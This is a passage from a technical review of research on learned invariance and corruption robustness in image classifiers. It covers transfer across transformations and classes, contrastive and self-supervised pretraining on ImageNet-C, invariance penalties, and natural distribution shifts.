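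Absolute scores also depend on how often the transformation is applied. A flip has a 50% chance of being applied, so half of all test pairs are identical and have a distance of zero. The same is true of greyscale, inversion and several others. A score of 0.3 for flips may therefore reflect a much larger change than the same score for rotation, which nearly always produces two different images. Comparing differently trained networks on the same transformation avoids this problem.

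### Exceptions between related transformations

In the full grid of 18 networks and 18 transformations, training on one transformation did sometimes increase invariance to another. Training on rotation or shear made networks more invariant to both kinds of flip, but training on flips did not increase invariance to rotation or shear. Training on either hue or greyscale increased invariance to the other.

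Similarity between the transformations may explain these exceptions. Many objects are roughly symmetrical, so a bottle turned upside down looks much like a bottle flipped vertically. A network trained on flips sees only one alternative to the original, so it is poorly prepared for every possible angle. Changing the hue and removing colour both make colour an unreliable clue. This explanation fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that transfer depends on similarity, although Speicher and colleagues did not test the explanation.

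In *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) found even fewer exceptions. They rendered untextured 3D models of objects on a black background and trained seven kinds of convolutional network on ten classes, including bottles, buses and tables. They trained each network with one of six transformations: shifting, rotation, scaling, or a change in brightness, contrast or viewpoint.

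They then tested the networks on objects from ten new classes. In each trial, they compared the network's representation of a target image with its representations of five candidate images, one of which showed the same object under another random transformation. The network was correct if that candidate had the highest cosine similarity to the target. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

Networks scored about 90% on the transformation they had trained on, except for viewpoint, where they scored about 70%. On other transformations, most did about as well as networks trained on untransformed objects. The only exceptions were networks trained on brightness or contrast, which also did better on the other of the two.

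This may be because the two changes usually both multiply every pixel value in an image by the same number, and the contrast change then adds a constant. A network that can ignore one has therefore already learned most of what it needs to ignore the other.

Speicher and colleagues do not mention brightness and contrast among their examples of transfer, and the choice of measure may be one reason. Suppose brightening an image changes its representation from (3, 4) to (6, 8). The direction is the same, so the cosine similarity is a perfect 1, but the ordinary distance used in the sensitivity score is 5. When Biscione and Bowers repeated part of their analysis with ordinary distance, the same networks looked less invariant, but those trained on transformed objects still looked clearly more invariant than those trained without them.

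Accuracy results are slightly more favourable to transfer. Zaidi and colleagues trained each network on one of 12 transformations and tested it on all 12. Training on blur helped slightly with noise, perhaps because it led the first layer to average over larger areas. All the networks were fairly accurate on images with colour changes, which they may already have learned to handle from natural variation in lighting.

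In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) varied the position, pose, size, lighting colour and background of 3D objects. They fine-tuned 11 pretrained models, or trained only a new final layer on top of them. When half of the training objects varied in one factor, robustness to the other factors improved by 1 to 3 points on average. The gains were largest between position and lighting colour, in both directions, which visual similarity does not obviously explain.

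Part of that benefit may be recovery from a loss caused by varying too few objects. When only 5% of objects varied in position or lighting colour, the accuracy lost to that factor rose to nearly 40 points, from about 5 points for position and 2 for lighting colour when no objects varied. The loss shrank as more objects varied. If losses to the other factors rose and fell in the same way, some of the apparent transfer between factors would be this recovery.

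*PICA-WAM* (2026), a robotics study, also found that invariance to familiar visual changes does not ensure invariance to unfamiliar ones. It trained robot-control models on video clips with changes such as blur and fog. Its score is like the sensitivity score, but compares the effect of a visual change with that of a real change in the robot's task. Training on altered clips alone left the later video layers sensitive to unseen changes, including glass blur, lighting and camera viewpoint.

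### What a missing invariance costs

Speicher and colleagues also measured how much these gaps affect accuracy. They trained networks on nested sets of one to eight transformations, froze them, and trained a new final layer on new objects with a smaller or larger set of transformations. Accuracy stayed close to 100% whenever the original training had included every transformation in the new task. It dropped considerably if any were missing, and further as more were missing.

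A similar effect appeared on real photographs. Networks were trained on half of the CIFAR classes with three transformations, then transferred to the other half. Networks whose training transformations matched those in the new task usually scored 10 to 20 points higher than networks trained with three others. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the wrong transformations needed roughly 20 times as many training images to make up the difference.

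Extra invariances did no harm in these tests, which supports training on a broad range of transformations, but they can do harm if a later task needs information that the network has learned to ignore. In another experiment, Speicher and colleagues pasted small, randomly chosen objects onto CIFAR-10 pictures and trained a network to classify the original pictures. A new final layer could then identify the pasted objects only 15% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With a network that had never seen pasted objects, it could identify them 56% of the time.

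### The same transformation on new objects

Applying a learned invariance to new objects is a separate ability from becoming invariant to a new transformation. In the main table, sensitivity rose from 0.14 to 0.15 on new objects and to 0.40 on other transformations, which eliminated the benefit of training.

Biscione and Bowers likewise found that invariance carried over well to new objects. Five objects from each of the ten classes were enough if the network saw them under many random transformations. Training on more untransformed objects did not help. The invariance also extended to photographs of real objects, though viewpoint accuracy fell to about 60%.

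They warn that retraining a network to classify the new objects may erase what it has learned. But when Speicher and colleagues retrained whole networks on a little data from the new task, those with the right invariances kept their advantage, though it shrank as the amount of data increased.

Invariance carries over less when the new images look very different. Compared with the baseline networks, training on a transformation cut sensitivity by 64% on new pasted objects but by only 16% on random patterns. The cut on CIFAR-10 was also 16%, and the other three architectures showed cuts of 16% to 33% there. Speicher and colleagues describe the transfer as medium to high, which seems generous for CIFAR-10.

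Realistic training images also made little difference on CIFAR-10, where networks trained on transformed random patterns had a sensitivity of 0.39 and those trained on photographed objects had a sensitivity of 0.37. But the pattern-trained networks were much more sensitive on new random patterns (0.44) than on the patterns they had trained on (0.12). They had evidently learned partly to recognise those particular patterns in every version.

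Other studies disagree about how far a learned invariance extends to unfamiliar images:

- *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, a 2018 study, found that training on shifted CIFAR-10 images improved invariance to shifts mainly for images prepared in the same way.
- In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020), networks gave steady outputs for rotated versions of images like those in training, but on unfamiliar images their steadiness varied much more from one training run to another.
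- *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* concludes that learned invariance "mildly generalizes" to unfamiliar data. Networks with rotation invariance built in did better, but only slightly.
- *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) trained small networks on handwritten digits, tested their invariance on random Gaussian data, and found it fairly robust.

### Classes with few transformed examples

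Transfer to new objects can also fail within a single training set. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, using 49 classes of handwritten Japanese characters. They made the classes unequal in size, with 4,828 training images in the largest and five in the smallest. They applied one random transformation to each image, either a rotation, a new background brightness, or a thickening or thinning of the strokes.

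Invariance was measured as the average KL divergence between the predicted probabilities for an image and for a transformed version of it, so full invariance would give 0.

For all three transformations, the networks were much less invariant on small classes than on large ones. Showing the small classes more often reduced the difference but did not remove it. In a control experiment, every class had five original characters, and larger classes contained more transformed copies of them. The pattern was the same, so small classes mainly lack variety in the transformations.

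Zaidi and colleagues trained networks on images in which some classes appeared transformed and the others appeared only in their ordinary form. As they increased the number of transformed classes, accuracy on transformed images of the other classes rose, and so did the invariance of individual neurons. With many transformed classes, the neurons were almost as invariant for the other classes as for the transformed ones. The gain in accuracy was large for blur and other filters, but only a few points for rotation by 90° or 180°. When few classes were transformed, the networks used the transformation as a clue to the class.

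Ibrahim and colleagues varied one factor in only 27 of 54 classes during training and found an average accuracy gap of 50 points for the other classes, more than double the gap with no variation in training. Only classes very similar to a varied one had smaller gaps. The same shortcut may explain this result. A model could have learned that an odd pose or unusual lighting indicates one of the varied classes, though they did not check for this.

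In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) found that transfer can fail even when networks see nearly every class under all the transformations. They trained networks on handwritten digits rotated to eight evenly spaced angles, leaving out only the upright images of one digit. The networks did far worse on those upright images than on ordinary test images. Adding more angles helped, but training for more than 1,000 epochs did not.

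Perin and Deny's theory treats a very wide network as labelling an image by its similarity to the training images. If upright 5s are missing from training and the digits are rotated to eight angles, the closest 5s are tilted by 45°, and an upright 3 may well be more similar to an upright 5. With 60 angles, the closest 5s are tilted by only 6°. The network then succeeds because it has seen nearly the same image, not because it has learned about rotation from other digits. Perin and Deny conclude that transfer requires distinct classes and closely spaced transformations.

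The studies are less contradictory than they look, because their designs differ in several ways.

| Study | Training classes seen transformed | Tested on | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biscione and Bowers | all 10, many versions of each object | 10 classes absent from training | strong, weaker for viewpoint |
| Speicher and colleagues | all 30, many versions of each object | objects absent from training | strong on similar images |
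| Zaidi and colleagues | from a few to nearly all | classes seen only untransformed | grows with the number, weak for rotation |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 27 of 54 | classes seen without variation | poor |
| Zhou and colleagues | all 49, but as few as 5 images each | the smallest classes | poor |
| Perin and Deny | 9 of 10 at every angle | the missing angle of the tenth | poor with few angles |

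In the two most successful designs, every training class appeared in many versions, so the transformation did not help identify the class. The test classes were also entirely new, so the networks had not learned to associate them with a particular appearance. Biscione and Bowers used only ten training classes, far fewer than most of the others. The share of classes that appear transformed may therefore matter more than the number that do, but Zaidi and colleagues' experiment can't separate the two because the total number of classes was fixed.

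Zhou and colleagues transformed every class, but most of the variety was in a few of them. Their rule for setting class sizes implies that only about six of the 49 classes had more than 100 images. Their smallest class had five images, so that character appeared in only five versions, whereas each of Biscione and Bowers' objects could appear in a great many.

The tests also differ in difficulty. Choosing among five candidates is easier than naming one of 388 people, as some of Zaidi and colleagues' networks had to do. This may partly explain why rotation carried over so well in one study and so poorly in the other. Another possible reason is that Biscione and Bowers used every angle, which meets Perin and Deny's condition of close spacing, while Zaidi and colleagues used single large turns.

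### Generating the missing examples

Zhou and colleagues also tried to supply the missing variety directly, using a learned generator similar to the one Robey and colleagues used for weather. The generator learned from the whole training set how images vary, without using class labels, and then made new versions of images from the small classes. It can apply only changes that already occur in the training set, so it does not protect against a new corruption.

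The networks became more evenly invariant across classes. When the small classes also appeared more often in training, average accuracy per class on the thickened and thinned characters rose from 39.5% to 49.2%. Unlimited use of the true transformation gave 53.6%. On a set of traffic signs with similarly unequal class sizes, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 75.2%, but only to 66.2% when the generator also altered images from large classes, probably because its images were less sharp than the originals. The generator brought no improvement on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that such a varied set needs a more powerful generator.

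## Contrastive pretraining tested on corruptions outside its training

Contrastive pretraining usually combines several transformations, whereas the experiments in the previous section trained each network on only one. A typical recipe crops each photograph at random, changes its colours and sometimes blurs it. Networks trained this way have often done better than ordinary ones on ImageNet-C. But in the comparison where their advantage was largest, the contrastive networks also had stronger augmentation. In a comparison with matched augmentation, their average advantage was only about one percentage point.

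In most of these experiments, researchers first train an *encoder*, which is the network without its final layer. They then freeze it and train a linear classifier on its representations. *Self-supervised* training of the encoder uses no labels, so the only positive for an image is another version of the same image.

### Supervised contrastive learning on ImageNet-C

Khosla and colleagues brought labels into the contrastive loss by treating all images of the same category as positives. If P(i) is the set of positives for anchor i, the loss is

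$$L_i^{\text{sup}} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i}\exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}.$$

In batches of 6,144 images, an anchor had about 13 positives, only one of which was another version of the same photograph. The loss therefore mostly pulls together representations of different photographs from the same class, such as different dogs or different buses. Any gain in robustness may come from this grouping as much as from invariance to the augmentations.

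The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the ImageNet-C corruptions at each severity.

| Network and loss | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 78.2 | 65.1 | 55.0 | 47.6 | 35.9 | 25.4 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 78.8 | 65.4 | 55.6 | 48.6 | 37.3 | 26.9 |
| ResNet-200, ordinary | 80.8 | 72.9 | 65.3 | 60.6 | 52.0 | 43.1 |
| ResNet-200, contrastive | 81.4 | 73.3 | 66.2 | 61.8 | 54.0 | 45.7 |

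The contrastive loss did better at every severity, and its lead grew as the corruption became stronger. For ResNet-200, the lead was 0.4 points at severity 1 and 2.6 at severity 5. The share of errors removed also rose, from 1.5% to 4.6%, so the lead did not grow only because heavier corruption leaves more errors to remove. The contrastive loss lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) from 52.4 to 50.6 for ResNet-200 and from 68.6 to 67.2 for ResNet-50.

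These gains are small compared with the accuracy lost to corruption. The contrastive ResNet-200 lost 36 points between clean images and severity 5, while the ordinarily trained one lost 38. With ordinary training, ResNet-200 was almost 18 points more accurate than ResNet-50 at severity 5, although the larger network also had stronger augmentation.

The comparison is fair in most respects. Khosla and colleagues used the same augmentation with both losses for a given network. They trained the contrastive ResNet-50 for 350 epochs and the contrastive ResNet-200 for 700. They also trained the ordinary ResNet-50 for up to 1,400 epochs and tried doubling its batch size, but neither change improved its accuracy on clean photographs.

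The two-stage procedure doesn't explain the gain either. Freezing an ordinary ResNet-50 and retraining its last layer lowered its clean accuracy from 77.1% to 73.7% and worsened its mCE from 68.4 to 73.3.

It is less clear whether the gain extends to unseen corruptions. The augmentation for ResNet-200 included colour changes and Gaussian blur, so the brightness, contrast and blur tests all resemble changes used in training. Fog, frost and JPEG compression resemble them less. The published scores are averages over all the corruption types, so they can't show which types improved.

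The contrastive ResNet-200 was also less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 10.3% at severity 5, against 5.2% for the ordinary network. A figure caption in the paper says that the contrastive loss avoids rising calibration error, but in the accompanying numbers it rises from 4.1% on clean images.

### A larger advantage and its likely cause

Islam, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a much larger benefit on ImageNet-C in *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning*. They trained ResNet-50s for 400 epochs with five objectives, using MoCo v2, a contrastive method that keeps a long queue of earlier representations as negatives.

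They also tested the networks on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, and ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. The last row of the table gives the result for a control, an ordinary network trained with the colour changes, greyscale and blur that contrastive methods use.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy |
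|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.6 | 60.8 | 35.8 | 3.4 |
| Self-supervised contrastive | 66.1 | 68.9 | 26.5 | 2.9 |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.3 | 54.2 | 42.0 | 7.4 |
| Ordinary + self-supervised | 77.5 | 54.3 | 41.0 | 7.7 |
| Supervised + self-supervised contrastive | 77.1 | 54.4 | 38.6 | 6.4 |
| Ordinary, contrastive augmentation | – | unclear | 41.2 | 8.0 |

The three contrastive objectives that used labels each reduced the error on ImageNet-C by more than six points. The network trained with the fourth objective, which was purely self-supervised, did worse than ordinary training on clean images and on all three shifted test sets.

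But the ordinary network in the first row was trained only with crops and flips. With the stronger augmentation, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points on ImageNet-R and 4.7 on ImageNet-A. This is nearly as large as the best contrastive gain on ImageNet-R and larger than the best on ImageNet-A.

On ImageNet-C, Islam and colleagues list a figure of 68.9 for this control, which is probably not a plain average error. If it were, the control would be worse than ordinary training. The same table gives 78.5 for a standard published ResNet-50. Such a network has a plain average error of about 61%, but scores 76.7 when its errors are divided by AlexNet's, which is much closer to the table's figure. If 68.9 is also relative to AlexNet, the control's plain error is about 55%, almost the same as the three best contrastive results.

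Khosla and colleagues' results support this reading. Their ordinary ResNet-50 with strong augmentation had an mCE of 68.6, so augmentation would explain almost all of the six-point advantage on ImageNet-C.

### Six self-supervised methods under increasing severity

Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues (2023), in *Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?*, tested six self-supervised ResNet-50s on all 19 ImageNet-C corruption types. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on clean ImageNet photographs.

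Only SimCLR uses the standard contrastive loss with negatives. SimSiam, BYOL and DINO train one branch of a network to match another. Barlow Twins makes two versions of an image agree while keeping the features from duplicating one another, and SwAV uses one version to predict the other's cluster. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over the five severities.

| Method | Pretraining epochs | Clean | All 19 types | Fog | Brightness |
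|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 200 | 33.1 | 76.0 | 89 | 48 |
| SimSiam | 100 | 31.7 | 75.8 | 90 | 50 |
| BYOL | 200 | 28.2 | 73.8 | 86 | 46 |
| Barlow Twins | 300 | 28.2 | 73.8 | 87 | 46 |
| DINO | 800 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 82 | 41 |
| SwAV | 200 | 29.5 | 70.5 | 79 | 41 |

Average error rose with severity for every method. SwAV and DINO did best at low severities, followed by BYOL and Barlow Twins, but all six methods had similarly high error rates at severity 5. However, snow, elastic distortion and saturation caused more errors at severity 2 than at severity 3. For elastic distortion, this matches the earlier finding that severity 2 changes an image more than severity 3 does.

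Chhipa and colleagues conclude that SwAV and DINO are relatively robust. But DINO trained for eight times as many epochs as SimSiam and started with the lowest clean error. Its error rose 47 points from clean to corrupted images, the largest rise of the six methods, while SwAV's rose 41.

Their table also includes a supervised ResNet-50 with a score of 76.7, but that score is relative to AlexNet, while those of the six other methods appear to be plain error rates. Their lower scores therefore don't show that they do better than supervised training. If their scores were also relative to AlexNet, Barlow Twins would misclassify only 26% of images with altered brightness, fewer than the 28.2% of clean images it gets wrong.

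The supervised network has a lower raw error rate than the six self-supervised networks. It misclassifies about 61% of images across the 15 main corruption types, while they misclassify between 73% and 78%. On fog, the supervised error is about 54%, and the lowest self-supervised error is 79%.

SimCLR's error rose by 15 points when the test changed the brightness, even though its training augmentation includes random brightness changes. The supervised network's error rose by only about 8 points. The test may include stronger brightness changes than the training did.

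The size of the self-supervised deficit also depends on the implementation. Islam and colleagues' self-supervised network had about the same clean error as SimCLR, but its ImageNet-C error was 69%, compared with 78% for SimCLR on the same 15 corruption types.

### Shuffled images and gamma distortion

A more favourable result for contrastive learning comes from corruptions that are stranger than those in ImageNet-C. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) reports tests of published networks, all pretrained on clean ImageNet photographs, on distorted versions of five other datasets. The distortions were of three kinds:

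- **Gamma distortion** replaces a pixel value x, from 0 to 255, with 255(x/255)^γ. With γ = 5, a mid-grey value of 128 becomes 8, and with γ = 0.2 it becomes 222.
- **Global shuffling** cuts the image into squares and rearranges them.
- **Local shuffling** leaves the squares in place but rearranges the pixels inside each one.

Each shuffle rearranged every image in the same way. The researchers froze the networks and classified each test image by its nearest neighbours among the representations of labelled images. They measured robustness by the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%.

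Shuffling the images reduced accuracy by 40% and 41% for two supervised ResNet-50s, and by 33% to 37% for nine self-supervised ones. The self-supervised networks' advantage was clearest on photographs of cars, where they lost 37% to 43% and the supervised networks lost 51% and 53%. Shuffling is a good example of an unseen corruption because the cropping, colour changes and blur used in training never rearrange an image.

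This result doesn't necessarily show greater invariance. The study describes each corruption as transforming an entire dataset. If that included the labelled comparison images, a network could do well by representing shuffled images of cars similarly to one another, even if it represented intact cars very differently.

Differences in training recipe may also explain some of the advantage. With vision transformers on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by an average of 49% for one supervised network, 38% for another (DeiT), and 36% and 34% for the two contrastive networks. The two supervised networks differed more from each other than DeiT did from either contrastive network.

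Contrastive learning lost more accuracy than supervised learning when the pretraining images were corrupted. On CIFAR-10 images with gamma distortion or shuffling, accuracy fell by an average of 17% for supervised training and 20% to 25% for four self-supervised methods. On 100 ImageNet categories, accuracy fell by 28% for MoCo v2. The paper gives the supervised drop on ImageNet as 6.65%, but the eight drops it lists average 11%.

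Much of this weakness came from shuffling each image before taking the random crops that formed the contrastive pairs. Two crops of a shuffled photograph can contain unrelated pieces in different arrangements, so they are poor examples of two views of one object.

In one CIFAR-10 test, MoCo's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.6% when the program cropped before shuffling. Its accuracy without shuffling was 82.6%, so the relative drop was 6%, about the same as for supervised training.

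### Spreading out the representations

The same study also tested whether one component of the contrastive objective could improve ordinary training. To the ordinary loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it added only a spreading term, like the second of the two that Wang and Isola identified. It measured the spread, or *uniformity*, by

$$U = -\log \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\Big[e^{-2\|g(x)-g(x')\|^2}\Big],$$

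where g(x) and g(x′) are the representations, scaled to length 1, of two random images. If all images had the same representation, U would be 0. If every pair of representations were at right angles, it would be 4.

The table gives accuracy in percent when the researchers added the term with a small weight, and when they subtracted it to encourage clustering.

| Training | Clean | Gamma distortion | Local shuffling | Global shuffling |
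|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 72.9 | 37.9 | 39.7 |
| Spreading term added | 94.2 | 74.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 |
| Spreading term subtracted | 94.6 | 71.5 | 36.2 | 37.9 |

The added term raised accuracy by more than four points on both kinds of shuffling, with no loss on clean images. The term does not compare two versions of an image, so it does not reward invariance. Some of the robustness of contrastive networks may therefore come from keeping more varied information about each image, which can still be useful when a corruption destroys the features a classifier normally relies on. The experiment is only a first test of this idea, since it covers one small network and three corruptions.

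### What the comparisons held constant

The studies differ in how well they separate the contrastive objective from everything else that changed.

| Study | Augmentation | Training length |
|---|---|---|
| Khosla and colleagues | same for both losses | 350 or 700 epochs for the contrastive loss, longer ordinary training also tried |
| Islam and colleagues, main results | colour changes, greyscale and blur mainly in contrastive training | 400 epochs for all |
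| Chhipa and colleagues | each method's own recipe | 100 to 800 epochs |
| *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*, published networks | each network's own recipe | varies |

All four compare networks of the same architecture, at least in their main tests. Training length matters less for the large advantage that Islam and colleagues found, because they trained all their networks for the same number of epochs. Unequal augmentation remains the main problem in their comparison, and their control on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A shows how large its effect can be.

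In the best-controlled comparison, by Khosla and colleagues, the contrastive loss does only slightly better. They also trained the contrastive network with labels, so the result is weak evidence for self-supervised learning.

### Penalising sensitivity directly

If contrastive training produces only weak invariance, training more strongly for invariance might improve robustness. *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (Foster, Pukdee and Rainforth, 2020) tested this by training SimCLR with and without an added penalty, keeping the architecture, augmentation and training length the same.

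The penalty applies to transformations with adjustable settings. Let α be the settings for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and let z(α) be the representation of an image under those settings. The method picks a random direction e, with every entry equal to 1 or −1, and measures the representation along it:

$$F(\alpha) = e \cdot \frac{z(\alpha)}{\|z(\alpha)\|}.$$

For an invariant network, F stays constant as α changes. Measuring how much F varies would require encoding each image under many settings. Foster and colleagues instead use the gradient of F, which predicts how much a small change in the settings would alter it. They draw a second group of settings, α′, and penalise the square of the predicted change:

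$$\text{penalty} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\nabla_\alpha F(\alpha)\cdot(\alpha'-\alpha)\big)^2\Big].$$

If only brightness varies and F rises by 0.5 for each unit of the brightness factor, moving from a factor of 1 to 1.2 changes F by 0.1, giving a penalty of 0.01. A single encoding provides the gradient, so comparing it with many values of α′ takes little extra computation.

The penalty made networks more invariant. Foster and colleagues fitted a linear model to predict the colour settings from the representations of CIFAR-10 images. With ordinary contrastive training, the model's squared error was 0.0353, about 13% lower than the error from always guessing the average setting (0.0408). With the penalty, the error was 0.0415, no better than guessing.

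The penalty also modestly improved classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 with MoCo v2, from 52.3% to 54.1% for a ResNet-18 and from 57.9% to 58.9% for a ResNet-50.

Foster and colleagues then made the colour changes stronger at test time. In training, the factors for brightness, contrast and saturation ranged from 0.6 to 1.4. For the test, they drew the factors from 1 − 0.8S to 1 + 0.8S, where S = 0.5 gives the training range. Networks trained with the penalty did better than those trained without it when S was larger.

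This test went beyond the training range for only some of the images. At S = 1, for example, each factor would range from 0.2 to 1.8, and half of its values would still fall within the training range.

They ran a clearer test on Spirograph, an artificial dataset of looping coloured curves. They trained networks on background colour values between 0 and 0.6, then tested them on values shifted upwards by as much as 0.4, which made the background harder to tell from the curve. They also shifted a setting that controls the curve's shape. The penalised representations withstood greater distortion, particularly when the background colours varied more.

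All of these tests increase or shift transformations that the networks were trained on. They are evidence of extrapolation within a transformation type, which corresponds to higher severity, but they do not show how the penalty affects noise, fog or any other new type.

### Averaging over several versions of a test image

Foster and colleagues also propose applying the training augmentations to a test image several times and averaging the resulting representations. Averaging combined with the penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 60.6% for the ResNet-18 and 64.4% for the ResNet-50, a much larger gain than the penalty alone produced.

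They prove that, for a fixed linear classifier with the usual classification loss, averaging more versions never raises the expected loss. The proof relies on the loss being convex, meaning that the loss at the average of several points is at most the average of the losses at those points. An average over ten representations is also the average of all the averages over five of them, so its expected loss can't be higher than with five.

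The proof does not require the test images to resemble the training images, so it also applies to a foggy test set. But it guarantees only that averaging over ten augmented versions is at least as good as averaging over five. The loss with ten may still be very high, and the theorem does not compare averaging with using the original image.

### What perfect alignment implies

A simple model helps explain why contrastive training protects against some changes and not others. Suppose two kinds of variables determine every image. *Content* fixes the label, and *style* covers everything else, such as colour and lighting. Augmentation keeps the content and redraws some of the style variables.

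Perfect alignment means that the two versions of every image have the same representation. If training reaches it, the encoder is continuous, and the redrawn variables can move to any nearby value, then small changes in those variables cannot change the representation anywhere in the training range. If such a change did alter the representation at some point, then by continuity it would also do so at nearby points. Augmentation would sometimes produce pairs with different representations, which contradicts perfect alignment.

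The argument covers only variables that the augmentation redraws, and only over the range in the training data, so it gives no guarantee for a brightness level beyond that range.

It also suggests that contrastive training may increase sensitivity to some nuisances. Suppose a few training photographs show fog and the augmentation never adds or removes it. Both versions of a foggy photograph are foggy, while most negatives are clear. Fog helps identify the matching pair, so the encoder can lower the loss by representing it. This might contribute to the high error rates in fog that Chhipa and colleagues found, although they did not test this explanation.

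### Average alignment and a new set of images

Real training never reaches perfect alignment, and a low average can hide a large failure on a rare transformation. Let p(t) be the probability that training applies transformation t to an image, and let d(t) be the average squared distance between the representations of clean images and their transformed copies. If each pair contains one clean image, the average misalignment is

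$$L = \sum_t p(t)\,d(t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d(t) \le \frac{L}{p(t)} \quad \text{when } p(t)>0.$$

The bound follows because no term in the sum is negative, so p(t)d(t) can't exceed the total. For representations of length 1, the squared distance is at most 4. Suppose L is 0.02.

| Share of training pairs with t | Limit on d(t) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 0% | none below 4 |

A limit on the average squared distance d(t) also limits the error rate. If d(t) is 0.04, at most 16% of images can move by more than 0.5, because a larger share would push the average above 0.04. So if the classifier is correct on every clean image and a move of up to 0.5 never changes its answer, its error rate under t is at most 16%. The same calculation gives no useful limit for the transformation that makes up 1% of training. The classifier could therefore have a high error rate on a new set of images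 that all have that transformation, even though the average misalignment in training was low.

These are worst-case limits, and networks often do better, as they did when Mintun and colleagues made impulse noise rare in training.

One remedy is to train on the worst transformation in the set instead of the average. If the largest d(t) is 0.04, the 16% limit applies to every transformation in the set, including those that are rare in training. It also applies to new images that use only those transformations, in any proportions. It does not cover a corruption outside the set unless further assumptions connect that corruption to the transformations inside.

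## Models trained on web images, and the LAION-C test

Almost all the tests so far alter existing photographs by a fixed procedure. In practice, a classifier is more often used on new photographs that differ from its training images in other ways, such as the camera, viewpoint or country. Taori and colleagues call these differences *natural* distribution shifts, and found that robustness to synthetic corruptions poorly predicts robustness to natural shifts. Models trained on huge collections of web images do better on many tests of both kinds. But those collections contain many images that resemble the test images, so it is hard to tell which corruptions and shifts are still unseen.

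### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Taori and colleagues tested their ImageNet models in 213 conditions. These included natural test sets such as ImageNetV2, a set of photographs collected by repeating the procedure for the original ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

Better classifiers tend to do better on every test. Among models trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness, accuracy on the standard test set predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to these ordinary models and defined the *effective robustness* of a model f as

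$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test usually score 70% on new photographs, and those that score 90% usually score 80%. A model that scores 80% and 75% then has an effective robustness of +5 points. One that scores 90% and 76% has −4 points, although it gets more of the new photographs right.

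A method can raise a model's effective robustness and still make it less accurate on the same test set. One test used short runs of similar video frames and counted a model as correct only if it classified every frame correctly. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one such set, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on it than an ordinary ResNet-50.

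Many models had high effective robustness to synthetic corruptions but little or none on ImageNetV2. The correlation between the two kinds of robustness was 0.24, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. Robustness to brightness changes or Gaussian blur was a better predictor than robustness to most other corruptions, but training on these two corruptions did not give models much effective robustness on new photographs.

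Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The best case was a network trained with 300 million extra images, whose accuracy fell by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had an accuracy 0.2 points lower than expected.

### When augmentation helps with real photographs

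Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion about synthetic tests. They built four natural test sets:

- **ImageNet-R**, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions described earlier.
- **Real Blurry Images**, 1,000 blurred photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr.
- **StreetView StoreFronts**, shopfronts of 20 kinds of business. The training photographs come from North America in 2019, and each test changes the country, the year or the camera.
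- **DeepFashion Remixed**, photographs of clothing that vary in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment is hidden.

The table gives error rates in percent for a ResNet-50 with several kinds of augmentation.

| Training | ImageNet-R | Shopfronts, North America | Shopfronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 62.1 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 58.5 | 29.9 | 59.3 |
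| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |
| AugMix | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |

Three of the four augmentations cut the error on ImageNet-R by at least five points. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix cut it by almost 11 points and barely changed the error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 categories. Every method that helped with ImageNet-C also helped with the real blurry photographs.

None of the augmentations helped much with French shopfronts, where the error was about twice as high as in North America. On the clothing photographs, the ordinary network's mean average precision fell from 77.6 to an average of 55.1 under the shifts. AugMix raised the average under the shifts to 57.3, but it also raised the score without them to 80.4, so it mostly produced a better classifier overall.

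The two groups' results agree more than their conclusions do. Taori and colleagues also tested models on ImageNet-R, where DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. The groups differ mainly in which natural shifts they emphasised.

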